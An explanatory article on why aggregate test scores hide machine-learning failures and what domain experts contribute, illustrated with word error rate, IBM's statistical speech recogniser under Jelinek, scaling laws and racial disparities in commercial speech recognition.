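# The role of domain expertise in finding unknown failures of machine-learning models

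## How test scores are computed and what they can hide

A machine-learning model is a program that gets its behaviour from examples. Developers give a speech recogniser many hours of recordings with their transcripts, or an X-ray classifier many images with their diagnoses, and a training procedure adjusts the model's internal numbers until its outputs come close to the right ones. Nobody writes down the resulting rules, and usually nobody can work them out by inspecting the finished model, so developers test it to see how well it works. A model can do well on those tests and still fail repeatedly on some kind of input that nobody thought to try.

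One view is that finding a model's unknown failures takes domain expertise, meaning trained knowledge of the model's subject, such as phonetics or radiology, rather than skill in machine learning. Two alternatives could reduce the need for specialists. More training data may remove a failure before anyone has to find it, and automated evaluation, in which a program chooses the test inputs, grades the outputs, or both, can run far more tests than any specialist. How much work remains for specialists depends a good deal on what a test score measures.

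The usual score comes from a held-out test set, which consists of examples that developers keep out of training and use afterwards to measure performance. These examples normally come from the same source as the training data. Rostamzadeh, Greer and colleagues (2021), in *Thinking Beyond Distributions in Testing Machine Learned Models*, point out that such a test shows how well a model generalises to new examples of the same kind, but does not guarantee how the model will behave in use. Developers then combine the results into an aggregate score, a single number such as average accuracy over the whole set. They can also compute this number for a slice, a subset of examples that share some property, such as coming from speakers of one dialect.

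A failure mode is a kind of input on which a model errs systematically, for a reason that someone could describe. A failure mode is known if the evaluators have a test for it, or if the model assigns low confidence to its answers there, so that an operator can pass those cases to a person. An unknown failure mode is one that nobody has thought to test for and on which the model is as confident as it is on other inputs.

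### Word error rate

In speech recognition the standard aggregate score is the word error rate (WER). Software lines up the machine's transcript with a reference transcript, which a human has made from the same recording, and counts the smallest number of word changes that turn one into the other:

$$\text{WER} = \frac{S + D + I}{N}$$

Here *S* is the number of wrong words (substitutions), *D* the number of missing words (deletions), *I* the number of extra words (insertions) and *N* the number of words in the reference transcript. Extra words increase the numerator but not the denominator, so a very bad transcript can score above 100%.

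Every error counts the same. Harrington, Wormald and Buckley (2026), in *A linguistic evaluation of transcription errors*, illustrate the consequence with a speaker who said "I was at home":

| Machine transcript | Error | WER |
|---|---|---|
| He was at home | one substitution | 1/4 = 25% |
| I was home | one deletion | 1/4 = 25% |
| I was not at home | one insertion | 1/4 = 25% |

If this is a suspect talking to the police, the missing "at" is harmless, but "he" gives the alibi to somebody else and "not" negates it. The WER formula doesn't account for these differences. To include them, somebody would have to judge how each error changes the meaning, which is slow and open to argument. Counting words is quick, and two laboratories that count the same way will get the same number, so the count is what gets published. Harrington and colleagues note that the Open ASR Leaderboard, a public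 ranking of speech recognisers, gives only WER and processing speed. Its best systems have a WER of around 4.4%, or roughly one error in every 23 words, but the score doesn't show which words are wrong.

Accuracy in image recognition has the same flaw. Rostamzadeh and colleagues give the example of a system that labels a person as an animal, an error that lowers its accuracy as much as mistaking a cat for a dog.

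### Averages and small groups

Suppose that 2% of a recogniser's users speak a dialect on which it has a WER of 40%, that its WER for everyone else is 5%, and that all users talk equally much. The average is

0.02 × 40% + 0.98 × 5% = 0.8% + 4.9% = 5.7%.

The developer now trains a new version. For the majority the error rate improves to 4%, and for the dialect speakers it worsens to 60%:

0.02 × 60% + 0.98 × 4% = 1.2% + 3.92% = 5.12%.

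In this invented example, the new version's aggregate score is about a tenth better than the old one's, even though the error rate for dialect speakers has risen from 40% to 60% of words. With the majority's error rate at 4%, the dialect speakers' rate would have to pass 89% before the average error rate rose above its old level. A group affects the average only in proportion to its share of the test set, and a group with no recordings in the test set does not affect it at all.

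Scoring the dialect speakers as a separate slice would expose the problem. This is easy once somebody has thought of the slice and the data record who belongs to it, but often the data don't. Rostamzadeh and colleagues describe a model that detects stop signs, where the standard evaluation ignores whether pedestrians or cyclists are also in the picture. If nobody labelled the cyclists, evaluators can't score that slice without going back through the images. Test data can also be divided into more slices than anyone could check, and scores on small slices are unreliable, since 2% of a 1,000-example test set is only 20 examples. Evaluators therefore have to choose which slices to score, and choosing well requires some idea of what might affect the model's performance.

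### How many tests a rare failure takes

A failure may also be too rare for the test set to contain a single case of it. If it occurs on a fraction *p* of inputs, one randomly chosen test misses it with probability 1 − *p*, and *n* independent tests all miss it with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*. For a 95% chance of meeting the failure at least once, that probability has to fall to 5%:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad n = \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p)} \approx \frac{3}{p}$$

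A tester needs about 3/*p* tests for a 95% chance of seeing a failure that occurs at a small rate *p*, because ln 0.05 is very nearly −3 and ln(1 − *p*) is very nearly −*p*. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) calculates that a failure on one input in a hundred takes 299 tests. A failure on one in ten thousand takes about 30,000. After *n* tests without a failure, the true failure rate could still plausibly be as high as 3/*n*, which is 0.3% for a thousand tests.

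In a widely used product, a 0.3% failure rate means an enormous number of failures. Evaluation sets for language models typically hold hundreds to thousands of queries, while deployed models process billions a day, according to *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025). A failure that occurs once in a million queries has about one chance in a thousand of appearing in a thousand-query test, but it occurs about a thousand times a day in a service that answers a billion queries daily. The difference in scale is enough to cause this, as Jones and colleagues stress, even when the test queries perfectly represent real use. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) also reports that models with similar scores may differ by an order of magnitude in the number of failures expected at deployment scale.

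Clean results still have value, as Kaur argues. When a failure is common, its absence is informative. For judging whether a model misbehaves on 1% or 0.5% of prompts, a run of 520 prompts with no failures provides 1.4 times as much evidence as a single observed failure would. The problem is limited to rare failures, for which no test set of feasible size is large enough.

These calculations assume that the tester draws inputs at random, but a tester who suspects where a model fails can test there instead. Suppose a model fails on half of the inputs in a slice that makes up one input in a thousand. Its overall failure rate is one in 2,000, and random testing needs about 6,000 tries to be likely to find a failure. Somebody who suspects the slice and draws tests from it needs only five, since the chance that the model passes all five is 0.5⁵, or about 3%. More generally, Kaur points out that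 the rate at which failures turn up depends on both the model and the testing procedure. In Kaur's illustration, which uses made-up rates, one run of a procedure that makes an unsafe model fail nine times in ten and an acceptable one only once in ten gives as much evidence as about 4,400 prompts from a fixed list on which the unsafe model fails once in a thousand. The example shows why a good guess about where to look can be worth more than a very large number of extra tests. But a procedure that makes good and bad models fail equally often gives no evidence about which kind is being tested.

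### Meeting an error and recognising it

When a model fails on a test case, its output is not marked as wrong. Someone has to compare it with a correct reference or judge it using knowledge that the model lacks.

Reference transcripts can also make a score misleading. If a transcriber writes "going to" where the machine wrote "gonna", the score counts an error even though the machine made no real mistake. It is worse for anyone looking for unknown failures when the transcriber mishears an unfamiliar accent in the same way as the machine, because the two transcripts then agree and the WER is zero. Many outputs, such as a long answer to a medical question, have no single correct text to compare with, so the score depends entirely on the judge.

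If a judge recognises only a fraction *r* of the failures that occur, failures register at the rate *rp*, and the number of tests needed to register one rises from 3/*p* to 3/(*rp*). A judge who spots one failure in ten therefore needs ten times as many tests. If the judge cannot spot a kind of failure at all, no number of tests will reveal it. Kaur similarly concludes that a scoring rule sets the failure rate by defining which events count as failures. A stricter judge can therefore make a category of failure detectable with a feasible number of tests when enlarging the test set cannot.

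### Equal scores, different models

Test scores can also hide differences that arise when developers train the same model several times. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training pipeline underspecified when it can return many different models that do equally well on held-out data. The data and the score determine how the model behaves on inputs like those in the test set, but its behaviour on other inputs may depend on accidents of training, such as the random seed, the arbitrary number that fixes the model's starting values and the order of the training examples.

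*How Underspecification Presents Challenges for Machine Learning* (D'Amour and Heller, 2021) describes an experiment on fifty image classifiers that shared a design and training data and differed only in their random seed. The fifty performed practically the same on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs. On some tests using pixelated, blurred or otherwise degraded versions of the photographs, their accuracy varied by orders of magnitude more than on the originals. Medical models behaved similarly. The performance of systems that detect diabetic eye disease varied more on pictures from a type of camera absent from training than their standard scores suggested. Skin-condition classifiers with stable overall scores varied in their performance on patients with particular skin types.

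In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together* (2019), McCoy, Min and Linzen trained 100 copies of BERT, a language model from Google, to decide whether one sentence follows from another. The copies differed only in the starting values of their final layer and in the order of the training examples. On the standard test, all 100 scored between 83.6% and 84.8%, and pairs of copies gave the same answer on an average of 93.1% of the examples. The researchers also tested the copies on HANS, a test set designed around sentence structure. In some of its items, the second sentence swaps the subject and object of the first. For example, "the doctor visited the lawyer" does not imply "the lawyer visited the doctor". Accuracy on these items ranged from 0% to 66%, where guessing would give 50%.

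A copy that scores 0% has accepted every swapped sentence. It behaves as though a sentence implies any other sentence built from its words. This overlap in words is a shortcut, a feature that predicts the right answer in the available data but is not what the model is meant to detect. The standard test could not distinguish copies that relied heavily on the shortcut from those that relied on it less, and a larger test set from the same source would have had the same weakness. People revealed the difference by asking what a reader with no grasp of syntax would get wrong and writing test sentences based on the answer.

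HANS is an artificial test, and BERT is small and old by present standards. Later work suggests that the problem is smaller in newer models but still present. Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, find that larger models trained from different seeds come to agree faster late in training, but that their agreement is less reliable on infrequent words than on frequent ones. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) reports on sets of five language models trained with the same data and settings. In some cases, the models' measured harmfulness varied substantially when randomness in training was combined with randomness in generating answers.

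D'Amour, Heller and colleagues recommend stress tests, which test how a model handles the specific demands of its application. In a passage that Datanami (2020) quotes, they suggest building these tests around each domain's requirements instead of settling on standard benchmarks. They say that covering the potential failure modes well "is a major challenge" (quoted in Discover's *Google Reveals Major Hidden Weakness In Machine Learning*). D'Amour and Heller add that the work often calls for domain expertise where the available data fall short. They base this recommendation on experience and did not test it in their experiments.

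### What published evaluations report

Researchers mostly do not report the results that would reveal these problems. For *Evaluation Gaps in Machine Learning Practice*, Hutchinson, Rostamzadeh and colleagues (2022) read 200 papers published between 2017 and 2021 at leading conferences on language processing, computer vision and medical imaging. Of the 195 that evaluated a model, 175 used test data from the same distribution as the training data, and 53 used data from a different one (some did both). Only 31 reported whether differences between models were statistically significant, and 26 gave error bars. Few papers broke scores down by slice. Hutchinson and colleagues trace the pattern to a chain of assumptions, including that all failures are equivalent and that the test data resemble the data the model will be used on. The sample covers only published papers, and companies may do more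 evaluation that they don't publish.

*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), a newer and larger review, found some of the same habits in tests for language models. Its 29 reviewers, specialists in language processing and machine learning, examined 445 benchmarks, or standard test sets. Just 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results, about the same proportion as reported significance in the older survey. Slightly over half (53.4%) offered any evidence that the benchmark measures what it is supposed to measure. More than a quarter took at least some of their questions from datasets chosen because they were easy to get. For grading, 81.3% relied at least partly on exact matching with a stored answer, and 13% on human ratings. These percentages are approximate because the reviewers' coding involved judgement, and pairs who read the same paper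 agreed only moderately.

### Four jobs for an expert

"Using domain experts" can mean several kinds of work, and disputes over whether experts are needed tend to run them together.

An expert may help build a model by supplying rules, features or constraints that it would not learn from the data alone. For example, *On Aligning Prediction Models with Clinical Experiential Learning* (2025) describes an attempt to build clinicians' expectations of how a risk model should behave into a model for prostate cancer.

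Choosing what to test is different work from designing a model, and the designers of HANS did it without changing BERT's design. Software engineers are used to choosing tests, and as Rostamzadeh and colleagues observe, the person who writes a test for a small piece of code knows how it should behave. For a trained model, the people with that knowledge are often specialists outside engineering, such as experts on language or the retina.

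Recognising a wrong output sometimes takes training. Anyone who can follow a recording will notice that the transcript has "He" where the speaker said "I". But most people cannot tell whether a model has misread a retinal photograph, including most of those who build such models.

Explaining the cause of an error means identifying which sound the recogniser confused, in whose speech, and next to which other sounds. Researchers can then predict where the error will recur, and use a single bad transcript to define a failure mode and a slice of the data that others can test.

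A person can do any one of these jobs without being able to do the others. A fluent listener who knows no phonetics can recognise a bad transcript without knowing what caused it. Evidence about one job therefore does not settle the rest. If a speech recogniser improves when its developers replace hand-written pronunciation rules with more recordings, they have learned something about building recognisers, but they still need somebody to find out whose speech it gets wrong.

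## IBM's speech recogniser and the gains from more data

People who doubt that a model's developers need domain experts often quote Frederick Jelinek, an information theorist who took charge of speech-recognition research at IBM in 1972. He reportedly said that his recogniser got better whenever he fired a linguist. The remark was a joke, but it reflected real results. Jelinek's group estimated its recogniser's parameters from recordings and text while most other researchers were writing rules, and its methods came to dominate the field.

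### The remark about linguists

Sources disagree about when he said it and in what words, and he may have made the joke twice. Moore (2005), in *Results from a Survey of Attendees at ASRU 1997 and 2003*, places it at a 1985 speech recognition workshop, in the form "Every time we fire a phonetician/linguist, the performance of our system goes up". Another version, "Whenever I fire a linguist our system performance improves", goes back to a talk Jelinek gave in December 1988 at a workshop in Wayne, Pennsylvania, on evaluating language-processing programs. Palmer and Finin's (1989) report on that workshop, *Workshop on the Evaluation of Natural Language Processing Systems*, records him speaking on the second day. The reference list of Jelinek's own 2005 article on the subject dates the talk to 1998, which is probably a misprint. Cox (2010), in *Outsiders' views of the value of linguistics*,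 notes that slides Jelinek showed in 2004 appear to give a 1988 paper as the source.

He was speaking that day about how to score parsers, programs that work out the grammatical structure of a sentence. If the 1988 date is right, Jelinek made the joke while trying to make computers better at analysing grammar. In the 2005 article, *Some of My Best Friends Are Linguists*, he accepted that he had said something like it, but wrote that he had never fired anyone. He explained that his group had wanted linguistic knowledge but had not found an efficient way to use it.

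The staffing history fits this account. In his 2009 lecture *The Dawn of Statistical ASR and MT*, Jelinek recalls that IBM's management decided at the start that the speech group would need linguists and lent it three from another department. Only four members of the group knew anything about speech at the time. The three linguists returned to their department around 1978, and in the same period IBM hired Jim and Janet Baker, who had built a statistical recogniser as graduate students. In a popular version of the story, a linguist resigned, an engineer took the job and the recogniser improved. Even if that happened, the engineer's arrival could explain the improvement as well as the linguist's departure, and the group was also changing its methods and its task in those years.

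### Speech as a noisy message

IBM's main competition came from a project that the US defence research agency ARPA set up in 1971, with linguists from several universities as consultants. Most of the project's systems matched sounds against stored templates or applied hand-written rules. The exception was the Bakers' system, Dragon, which used statistics much as IBM did. Jelinek thought Dragon was clearly the best of the project's recognisers, but he was not neutral, because his own group at IBM used a similar method.

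Jelinek and his colleague Lalit Bahl had both written doctoral theses in information theory, which includes the mathematics of sending messages over unreliable lines. They treated speech as a message of this sort. The speaker starts with a string of words, *W*. The voice, the microphone and the first stage of processing together act as a noisy channel that turns the words into a signal, *A*. The recogniser receives only *A* and has to find the most probable *W*:

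$$\hat{W} = \arg\max_{W} P(W \mid A) = \arg\max_{W} P(A \mid W)\,P(W)$$

The expression "arg max" means the *W* that makes the following quantity largest. The right-hand side follows from the middle by Bayes' rule, under which *P*(*W* | *A*) equals *P*(*A* | *W*) × *P*(*W*) / *P*(*A*). The signal *A* is the same for every *W* the recogniser considers, so *P*(*A*) doesn't affect which *W* gives the largest value and can be left out.

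This splits the problem into two parts that developers can work on separately. *P*(*A* | *W*) is the acoustic model, the probability of this signal if the speaker said these words. *P*(*W*) is the language model, the probability that somebody would say these words. Both names come from IBM.

Suppose a speaker says "I was at home" but the signal fits "I was a tome" three times better. If the language model makes "I was at home" ten thousand times more probable, the recogniser still picks the correct phrase, which is more than three thousand times more probable overall. But when a speaker uses a phrase that is rare in the training text, the language model gives a higher probability to a more common phrase that sounds similar, and the recogniser may print that instead.

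### The acoustic model

IBM's programs cut the recording into hundredths of a second and replaced each piece with one of 200 symbols, which they had derived automatically from a sample of speech. The signal *A* was then a string of these symbols.

A pronunciation lexicon listed the sounds, or phones, in each word, so that "table" became T EI B L. Each phone had a hidden Markov model, a short chain of states with a probability for every move between states and for every symbol that a move can produce. Joining the chains for a word's phones gives a model of the word, and joining word models gives a model of the sentence. The acoustic model's *P*(*A* | *W*) is the probability that the chain for *W* produces the string *A*. The developers estimated all these probabilities from recordings of known sentences, so they didn't have to specify by hand how a "T" appears in a signal.

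A "T" sounds different before different vowels, so the group later made its model of each phone depend on the phones on either side. With about 50 phones, a separate model for every combination would have meant 50³ = 125,000 models, too many to estimate from the available recordings. The group therefore used an automatic clustering method to merge contexts.

IBM's recogniser still relied on ideas from the study of speech. Phones, pronunciation lexicons and the influence of neighbouring sounds provided the structure within which IBM estimated the system's parameters. By 1989 other developers of hidden Markov recognisers had reported that knowledge of a language's sound system improved their results, but they also warned that detailed linguistic structure can add so many parameters that the gains disappear. This may be part of why Jelinek's group had so much trouble using what the linguists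 knew, since even a real distinction between two sounds makes a recogniser worse if the developers have too few examples of each.

### Counting words instead of writing a grammar

At first, IBM's recogniser only had to handle sentences from an artificial grammar, such as "Some matters rejected the radio during the capitol". The grammar's designers had set the probability of every choice in it, so they knew *P*(*W*) exactly and did not need to estimate a language model. The group measured the difficulty of such a task by its perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely words that could come next. IBM's grammar had a perplexity of about 7, compared with 2 for the ARPA project's grammar.

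Around 1978 the group moved on to real sentences from IBM's internal correspondence, with a vocabulary of 5,000 words, and no longer knew *P*(*W*). Stan Petrick, one of the linguists on loan, had told his colleagues, "Don't worry, I will just make a little grammar". He never did, and the line became a standing joke in the group.

Even a finished grammar might not have been enough. Grammars usually just separate the sentences that English allows from those it doesn't, and "I was a tome" is allowed. The formula depends on how much more probable one allowed sentence is than another.

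At the suggestion of the computer scientist John Cocke, the group used trigrams, or sequences of three words. A trigram model treats the probability of each word as depending only on the two words before it, and multiplies these probabilities along the sentence. To estimate one of them, count how often the three words occur together in a large body of text and divide by how often the first two do:

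$$f(w_3 \mid w_1, w_2) = \frac{C(w_1, w_2, w_3)}{C(w_1, w_2)}$$

The trouble is that a vocabulary of 5,000 words allows 5,000³ = 125 billion trigrams, and no body of text available to IBM could contain more than a small part of them. A trigram missing from the text gets a count of zero. Its probability is then zero, and so is the probability of every sentence that contains it, so the recogniser is certain to make a mistake whenever somebody says one. IBM's solution was smoothing, which mixes the trigram estimate with estimates from shorter sequences:

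$$\hat{P}(w_3 \mid w_1, w_2) = \lambda_3 f(w_3 \mid w_1, w_2) + \lambda_2 f(w_3 \mid w_2) + \lambda_1 f(w_3)$$

The three weights are non-negative and add up to 1. If "at home tonight" never occurs in the text, "tonight" follows "home" once in a hundred times, and one word in two thousand is "tonight", then weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 give "tonight" an estimated probability after "at home" of 0.6 × 0 + 0.3 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.0005 = 0.00305. This is small but not zero, so the recogniser can still choose the phrase if the acoustic model scores it highly.

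A model like this leaves out most of what a linguist knows about English. It can't connect a verb with a subject five words earlier. Mark Liberman, a linguist who knew Jelinek, recalls in a comment under Language Log's *Obituary for Fred Jelinek at Computational Linguistics* (2010) that Jelinek's favorite adjective for such models was "moronic". Liberman thinks Jelinek meant this as a challenge to himself and others, and believed that provably better models were hard to make. Outsiders were more dismissive. Bob Moore, one of the colleagues whose memories appear in Chelba (2010), *Remembering Fred Jelinek*, heard Jelinek speak in 1984 and was sure that the approach "could not possibly be useful", though he later adopted it himself.

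### Attempts to add grammar

IBM's researchers tried to improve the language model by taking account of the parts of speech of the preceding words, such as whether they were nouns or verbs. This didn't help, probably because a trigram model already uses the two preceding words themselves, which usually indicate their parts of speech. More complicated language models based on decision trees did bring an improvement, but the group thought it too small to justify the extra work. Jelinek adds that the huge amount of text now on the internet further weakens the case for them.

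The researchers were still "sure", in Jelinek's word, that grammar would help if they could learn it from data. They needed a treebank, a large collection of sentences with their grammatical structure marked. In 1987 they commissioned one from the University of Lancaster, where two professors had already directed work on a smaller one. IBM wanted a large treebank, even if its quality suffered somewhat. It also wanted intelligent native speakers, not linguists, to mark the sentences, on the theory that their mistakes would cancel out. According to Jelinek, the annotators were Lancaster housewives, and their leader had dropped out of high school.

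Annotation mistakes tend to cancel out in a large collection if they are random. If each annotator occasionally attaches a phrase to the wrong word, the right analysis is still the most frequent, and a model that learns from the counts will find it. But if untrained readers all misunderstand a construction in the same way, the wrong analysis is the most frequent, and more annotation reinforces it. A test set labelled by the same annotators would count the model's copy of their mistake as correct. A linguist might notice the problem. Jelinek gives no figures for how often annotators made shared mistakes, so we can't tell from his account how much the group lost by doing without linguists.

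When the group took up machine translation in 1987, it chose to translate from French into English, partly because its members knew English well enough to judge the results. None of them spoke French, and several took lessons. They saw no need for experts to write translation rules, but they made sure they could recognise a bad translation.

### How a fixed score came to settle arguments

IBM's approach also changed how researchers decided who was right. In a 1969 letter, John Pierce, an executive at Bell Laboratories, had attacked speech recognition as a field that learned nothing from its failures. He wrote that researchers built elaborate systems that did little or failed in obscure ways, and that the work "has been an experience, not an experiment". According to Liberman's 2010 obituary, *Fred Jelinek*, the letter led most American laboratories to leave the field or turn to very small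 problems.

Jelinek's group answered Pierce by comparing methods on the same training and test recordings, with a score calculated by a program, so anyone could see which did better. DARPA (formerly ARPA) adopted the procedure for a new speech programme in 1986 and had laboratories compete on shared data. Some researchers complained that the constant testing made them feel they were back in kindergarten. Liberman nevertheless credits the procedure with decades of small improvements that together made speech recognition and translation usable.

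Such a score is hard to dispute, and it protected the field from persuasive people with bad ideas. It also meant that a linguist's contribution counted only if it improved the score. Palmer and Finin report that in a 1989 evaluation of programs that extract information from messages, a program that handled 60% of linguistic phenomena robustly could beat one that handled 80% but only in ideal conditions. They thought this was fair to users, who care about the answer, but suggested that tests showing how a program reached its answer could be more useful to developers.

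Their report also describes a plan for such tests in a treebank project at the University of Pennsylvania, which followed many of Jelinek's suggestions. The project would score parsers overall and by type of construction, for example by the percentage of prepositional phrases that a parser attached correctly. These slices of the test set come from linguistics, so linguistic knowledge that had done little for IBM's language model was useful for deciding what to measure.

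### The general case for data and its best reply

*The Bitter Lesson* (Sutton, 2019) argues from seventy years of AI research that general-purpose methods that exploit computing power beat all others by a large margin in the long run. Its examples include speech recognition, chess, Go and computer vision. Sutton attributes this pattern to the falling cost of computation. The available computing power hardly changes during a single research project, so building in human knowledge is one of the few ways to get better results. Over a slightly longer period, computing power grows enormously, and methods that can use it overtake those that depend on their designers' knowledge.

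This argument is stronger than Jelinek's joke because it is consistent with experts helping at first. A linguist improving a recogniser this year wouldn't refute it, since the rule predicts a real gain that a larger model with more data will soon exceed. IBM's decision-tree language models fit the pattern. They were better than plain trigrams, but Jelinek thought they were not worth the effort once the internet supplied far more text to count.

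The best reply concerns where the data come from. In *The human knowledge loophole in the 'bitter lesson' for LLMs*, Rogers (2026) separates a "soft" reading of the essay, that methods built on human knowledge have historically lost to methods built on computation, from a "hard" one, that scale is enough. The hard reading fits games best, because a program can generate as many new games as needed by playing itself. Facts and patterns of language have to keep coming from people. Rogers argues that a model can produce more examples of what a summary looks like but can't supply the facts that belong in one. Sutton has conceded part of this. In September 2025 he described large language models as a way of using massive computation, but added that "they're also a way of putting in lots of human knowledge".

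Rogers is right that computation alone did not produce these systems. But most of the human knowledge in them comes from ordinary speakers and writers, as it did in IBM's office correspondence, so developers may need the knowledge of millions of people without needing a linguist. Rogers makes a stronger case for experts by pointing out that training data easily cover frequent patterns, while the many rare ones are "neither covered nor known". Developers can collect more examples of patterns they know are missing, but they can only hope that a larger collection will include the ones nobody on the team knows about.

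### What more data buys today

Modern speech recognisers are neural networks, which learn from recordings and transcripts with even less built-in knowledge of phonetics than IBM's system had. Researchers describe the networks' progress with scaling laws, which are equations that relate a model's error rate to its size, the amount of training data or the computing power used to train it.

The *OWLS* project (2025) trained multilingual recognisers on between 11,000 and 360,000 hours of speech. Adding hours brought quick gains that soon levelled off unless the new recordings were of new kinds. Larger models helped most where data were scarcest, reducing the error rate from 59% to 45% on the 50 languages with the fewest recordings. This substantial gain required no expert on those languages, as Sutton would predict, but a transcript with a 45% error rate is still of little use to most people.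 In *OLMoASR* (2025), a small English recogniser trained on 20 times as much data improved by 2.1 percentage points on short recordings, an average of about half a point per doubling of the data.

For a single language, a study of Kinyarwanda, which is spoken mainly in Rwanda, reports a WER of 9.82% after training on 200 hours of speech and 7.14% after 1,400. Seven times the data removed 27% of the errors. Scaling laws often take the form of a power law,

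$$\text{WER} = b\,x^{a}$$

where *x* is the number of hours. Dividing the equation for 1,400 hours by the one for 200 hours gets rid of *b*:

$$\frac{7.14}{9.82} = 7^{a} \quad\Rightarrow\quad a = \frac{\ln 0.727}{\ln 7} \approx -0.16$$

The other constant, *b*, is about 23.4. To halve the error rate, the developer has to multiply the data by a factor *k* for which *k*^*a* = 1/2. With the unrounded value of *a*, *k* is about 69.

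| Hours of speech | WER | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 9.82% | measured |
| 1,400 | 7.14% | measured |
| 9,800 | 5.2% | formula |
| 98,000 | 3.6% | formula |

The last row represents about eleven years of continuous speech in one language. These figures only illustrate how a power law behaves. A curve with two adjustable constants will pass exactly through any two such points, so the fit is no evidence that Kinyarwanda recognisers follow this law. The formula also has the error rate falling towards zero, whereas in practice unintelligible recordings and wrong reference transcripts keep it above zero.

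The same formula gives a rough estimate of how much extra data expert help could replace. Cutting the error rate by 10% would take about 1.9 times the data, so a linguist whose advice achieved the same cut would save the developer from nearly doubling the collection. Nearly doubling a 200-hour collection might be cheap, but doing the same with 98,000 hours would not be, unless the extra recordings already existed.

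These results concern the average error rate, and adding data can be a very inefficient way to fix a failure that affects few people. Suppose 2% of a 1,400-hour collection, or 28 hours, is in some dialect. Doubling the collection in the same proportions takes another 1,400 hours of recording and adds only 28 hours of the dialect. A developer who knows that the recogniser fails on the dialect can record those 28 hours directly, for a fiftieth of the effort. This fits the finding in *OWLS* that gains level off without new kinds of data. Gaps between accents have also persisted in newer systems trained on far more data than the old ones.

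IBM's test could not have revealed such a gap. Its readers paused between words as they read office correspondence into a close microphone, and the group trained a separate acoustic model for each reader, so the recogniser never had to transcribe an unfamiliar speaker's accent. On that test and many larger ones since, expert knowledge of language did little to improve the models' scores. Finding the errors that the scores leave out is a separate task, which Jelinek's linguists were never given.

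## Speech recognition errors on African American English and other accents

African American English, which many Black Americans speak to varying degrees, has its own rules of pronunciation and grammar. For example, a speaker can leave out "is" or "are" where standard English allows a contraction, so "he's a pastor" can become "he a pastor". Linguists described this rule in the 1960s, decades before anyone checked how commercial speech recognisers handled such sentences.

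In *Effects of Talker Dialect, Gender & Race on Accuracy of Bing Speech*, an early study of these errors, Tatman and Kasten (2017) found that the accuracy of YouTube's automatic captions differed by race and dialect, with the fewest errors for white speakers and for speakers of General American. The differences in Microsoft's Bing Speech were not statistically reliable.

### Five commercial recognisers

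Most later work starts from *Racial disparities in automated speech recognition* (Koenecke, Nam and colleagues, 2020), which tested recognisers from Amazon, Apple, Google, IBM and Microsoft on recorded interviews. The interviews with Black speakers came from the Corpus of Regional African American Language (CORAAL), a collection by sociolinguists, who study how language varies between social groups. The interviews with white speakers came from a similar collection, Voices of California.

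The researchers cut out snippets of 5 to 50 seconds in which only the interviewee talks. They then matched the two collections so that both had similar distributions of speaker age, gender and snippet length. This left 2,141 snippets from 73 Black speakers and 2,141 from 42 white speakers, or 19.8 hours in all.

The average word error rate across the five systems was 35% for Black speakers and 19% for white speakers. Microsoft's recogniser, the best overall, had error rates of 27% and 15%, and Apple's, the worst, had 45% and 23%. Black men had the highest error rate, at 41%, compared with 30% for Black women, 21% for white men and 17% for white women.

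The gap looks larger in the worst transcripts. If a WER above 50% makes a transcript unusable, the transcripts were unusable for 23% of the Black speakers' snippets and 1.6% of the white speakers'. That is a ratio of about 14 to 1, compared with less than 2 to 1 for average error rates.

### Tracing the gap to pronunciation

Like IBM's early system, these recognisers generally combined an acoustic model with a language model, and either could have caused the gap. Koenecke and colleagues had to test the possible explanations without seeing inside the commercial systems.

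The researchers first checked whether the systems lacked some of the speakers' words, since a recogniser can't output a word outside its vocabulary. They collected every word that a system had output in its transcripts and treated the list as its minimum vocabulary. Google's list covered 98.7% of the words Black speakers used and 98.6% of those white speakers used. The other systems' figures were similar, so missing words could not explain the gap.

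To test the language models, the researchers used perplexity, the measure that IBM's group had applied to its artificial grammar. It is lower when a model predicts a text better. For a text of *N* words, *x*₁ to *x*_*N*, it is

$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{i=2}^{N}\log P(x_i \mid x_1,\ldots,x_{i-1})\right)$$

where *P* is the probability that the model gave to each word after the words before it. If every word had a probability of 1/50, the perplexity is 50. A single surprising word can raise it a lot. Three words with probabilities of 1/10, 1/10 and 1/1,000 have a perplexity equal to the cube root of 100,000, or about 46, whereas three with probabilities of 1/10 have a perplexity of 10.

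The companies' language models were not public, so the researchers used three public ones, assuming these had similar statistical properties. All three predicted the Black speakers' words better. GPT-2, an early model from OpenAI, had an average perplexity of 45 for Black speakers and 55 for white speakers. This may be partly because the Black speakers used fewer different words (5,651, compared with 6,280).

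This average hid a problem with grammar, because sentences that leave out "is" or "are" were too rare in the speech as a whole to affect it much. GPT-2's perplexity was 305 for "he a pastor" but 67 for "he's a pastor", and 570 for "where they from" but 20 when "are" was included. The researchers knew to test such sentences because linguists had already described the missing verb.

The most direct test used 206 phrases of five to eight words, such as "and my mother was a", that a Black speaker and a white speaker of the same gender and about the same age had both said. Averaged over the five systems, the WER on these phrases was about 19% for Black speakers and 10% for white speakers. Because the wording was identical, vocabulary and grammar cannot explain the difference. Koenecke and colleagues concluded that the acoustic models had trouble with Black speakers' pronunciation and rhythm. They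 inferred that the likely cause was too little audio from Black speakers in the training data, which they had not seen.

### Dialect density

Race alone didn't explain the error rates, since the rate for Black speakers in Rochester, New York, was close to that of the white speakers in California. To find out why, a linguist familiar with African American English listened to 150 snippets, 50 from each of the three places where the Black speakers lived, and noted every dialect feature. Dialect density is the number of these features per word.

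One speaker said, "Well at that time it was Carolina Enterprise, but it done changed name." The linguist counted three pronunciation features, such as the dropped final consonant in "at", and two grammar features, such as "done changed". The sentence has 13 words, so the density of these features is 5/13, or 0.38.

| Place | Speakers | Recording | Median WER | Mean dialect density |
|---|---|---|---|---|
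| Princeville, North Carolina | 21 Black | 2004, cassette | 38% | 0.19 |
| Washington, DC | 39 Black | 2016, digital | 31% | 0.088 |
| Rochester, New York | 13 Black | 2016, digital | 20% | 0.047 |
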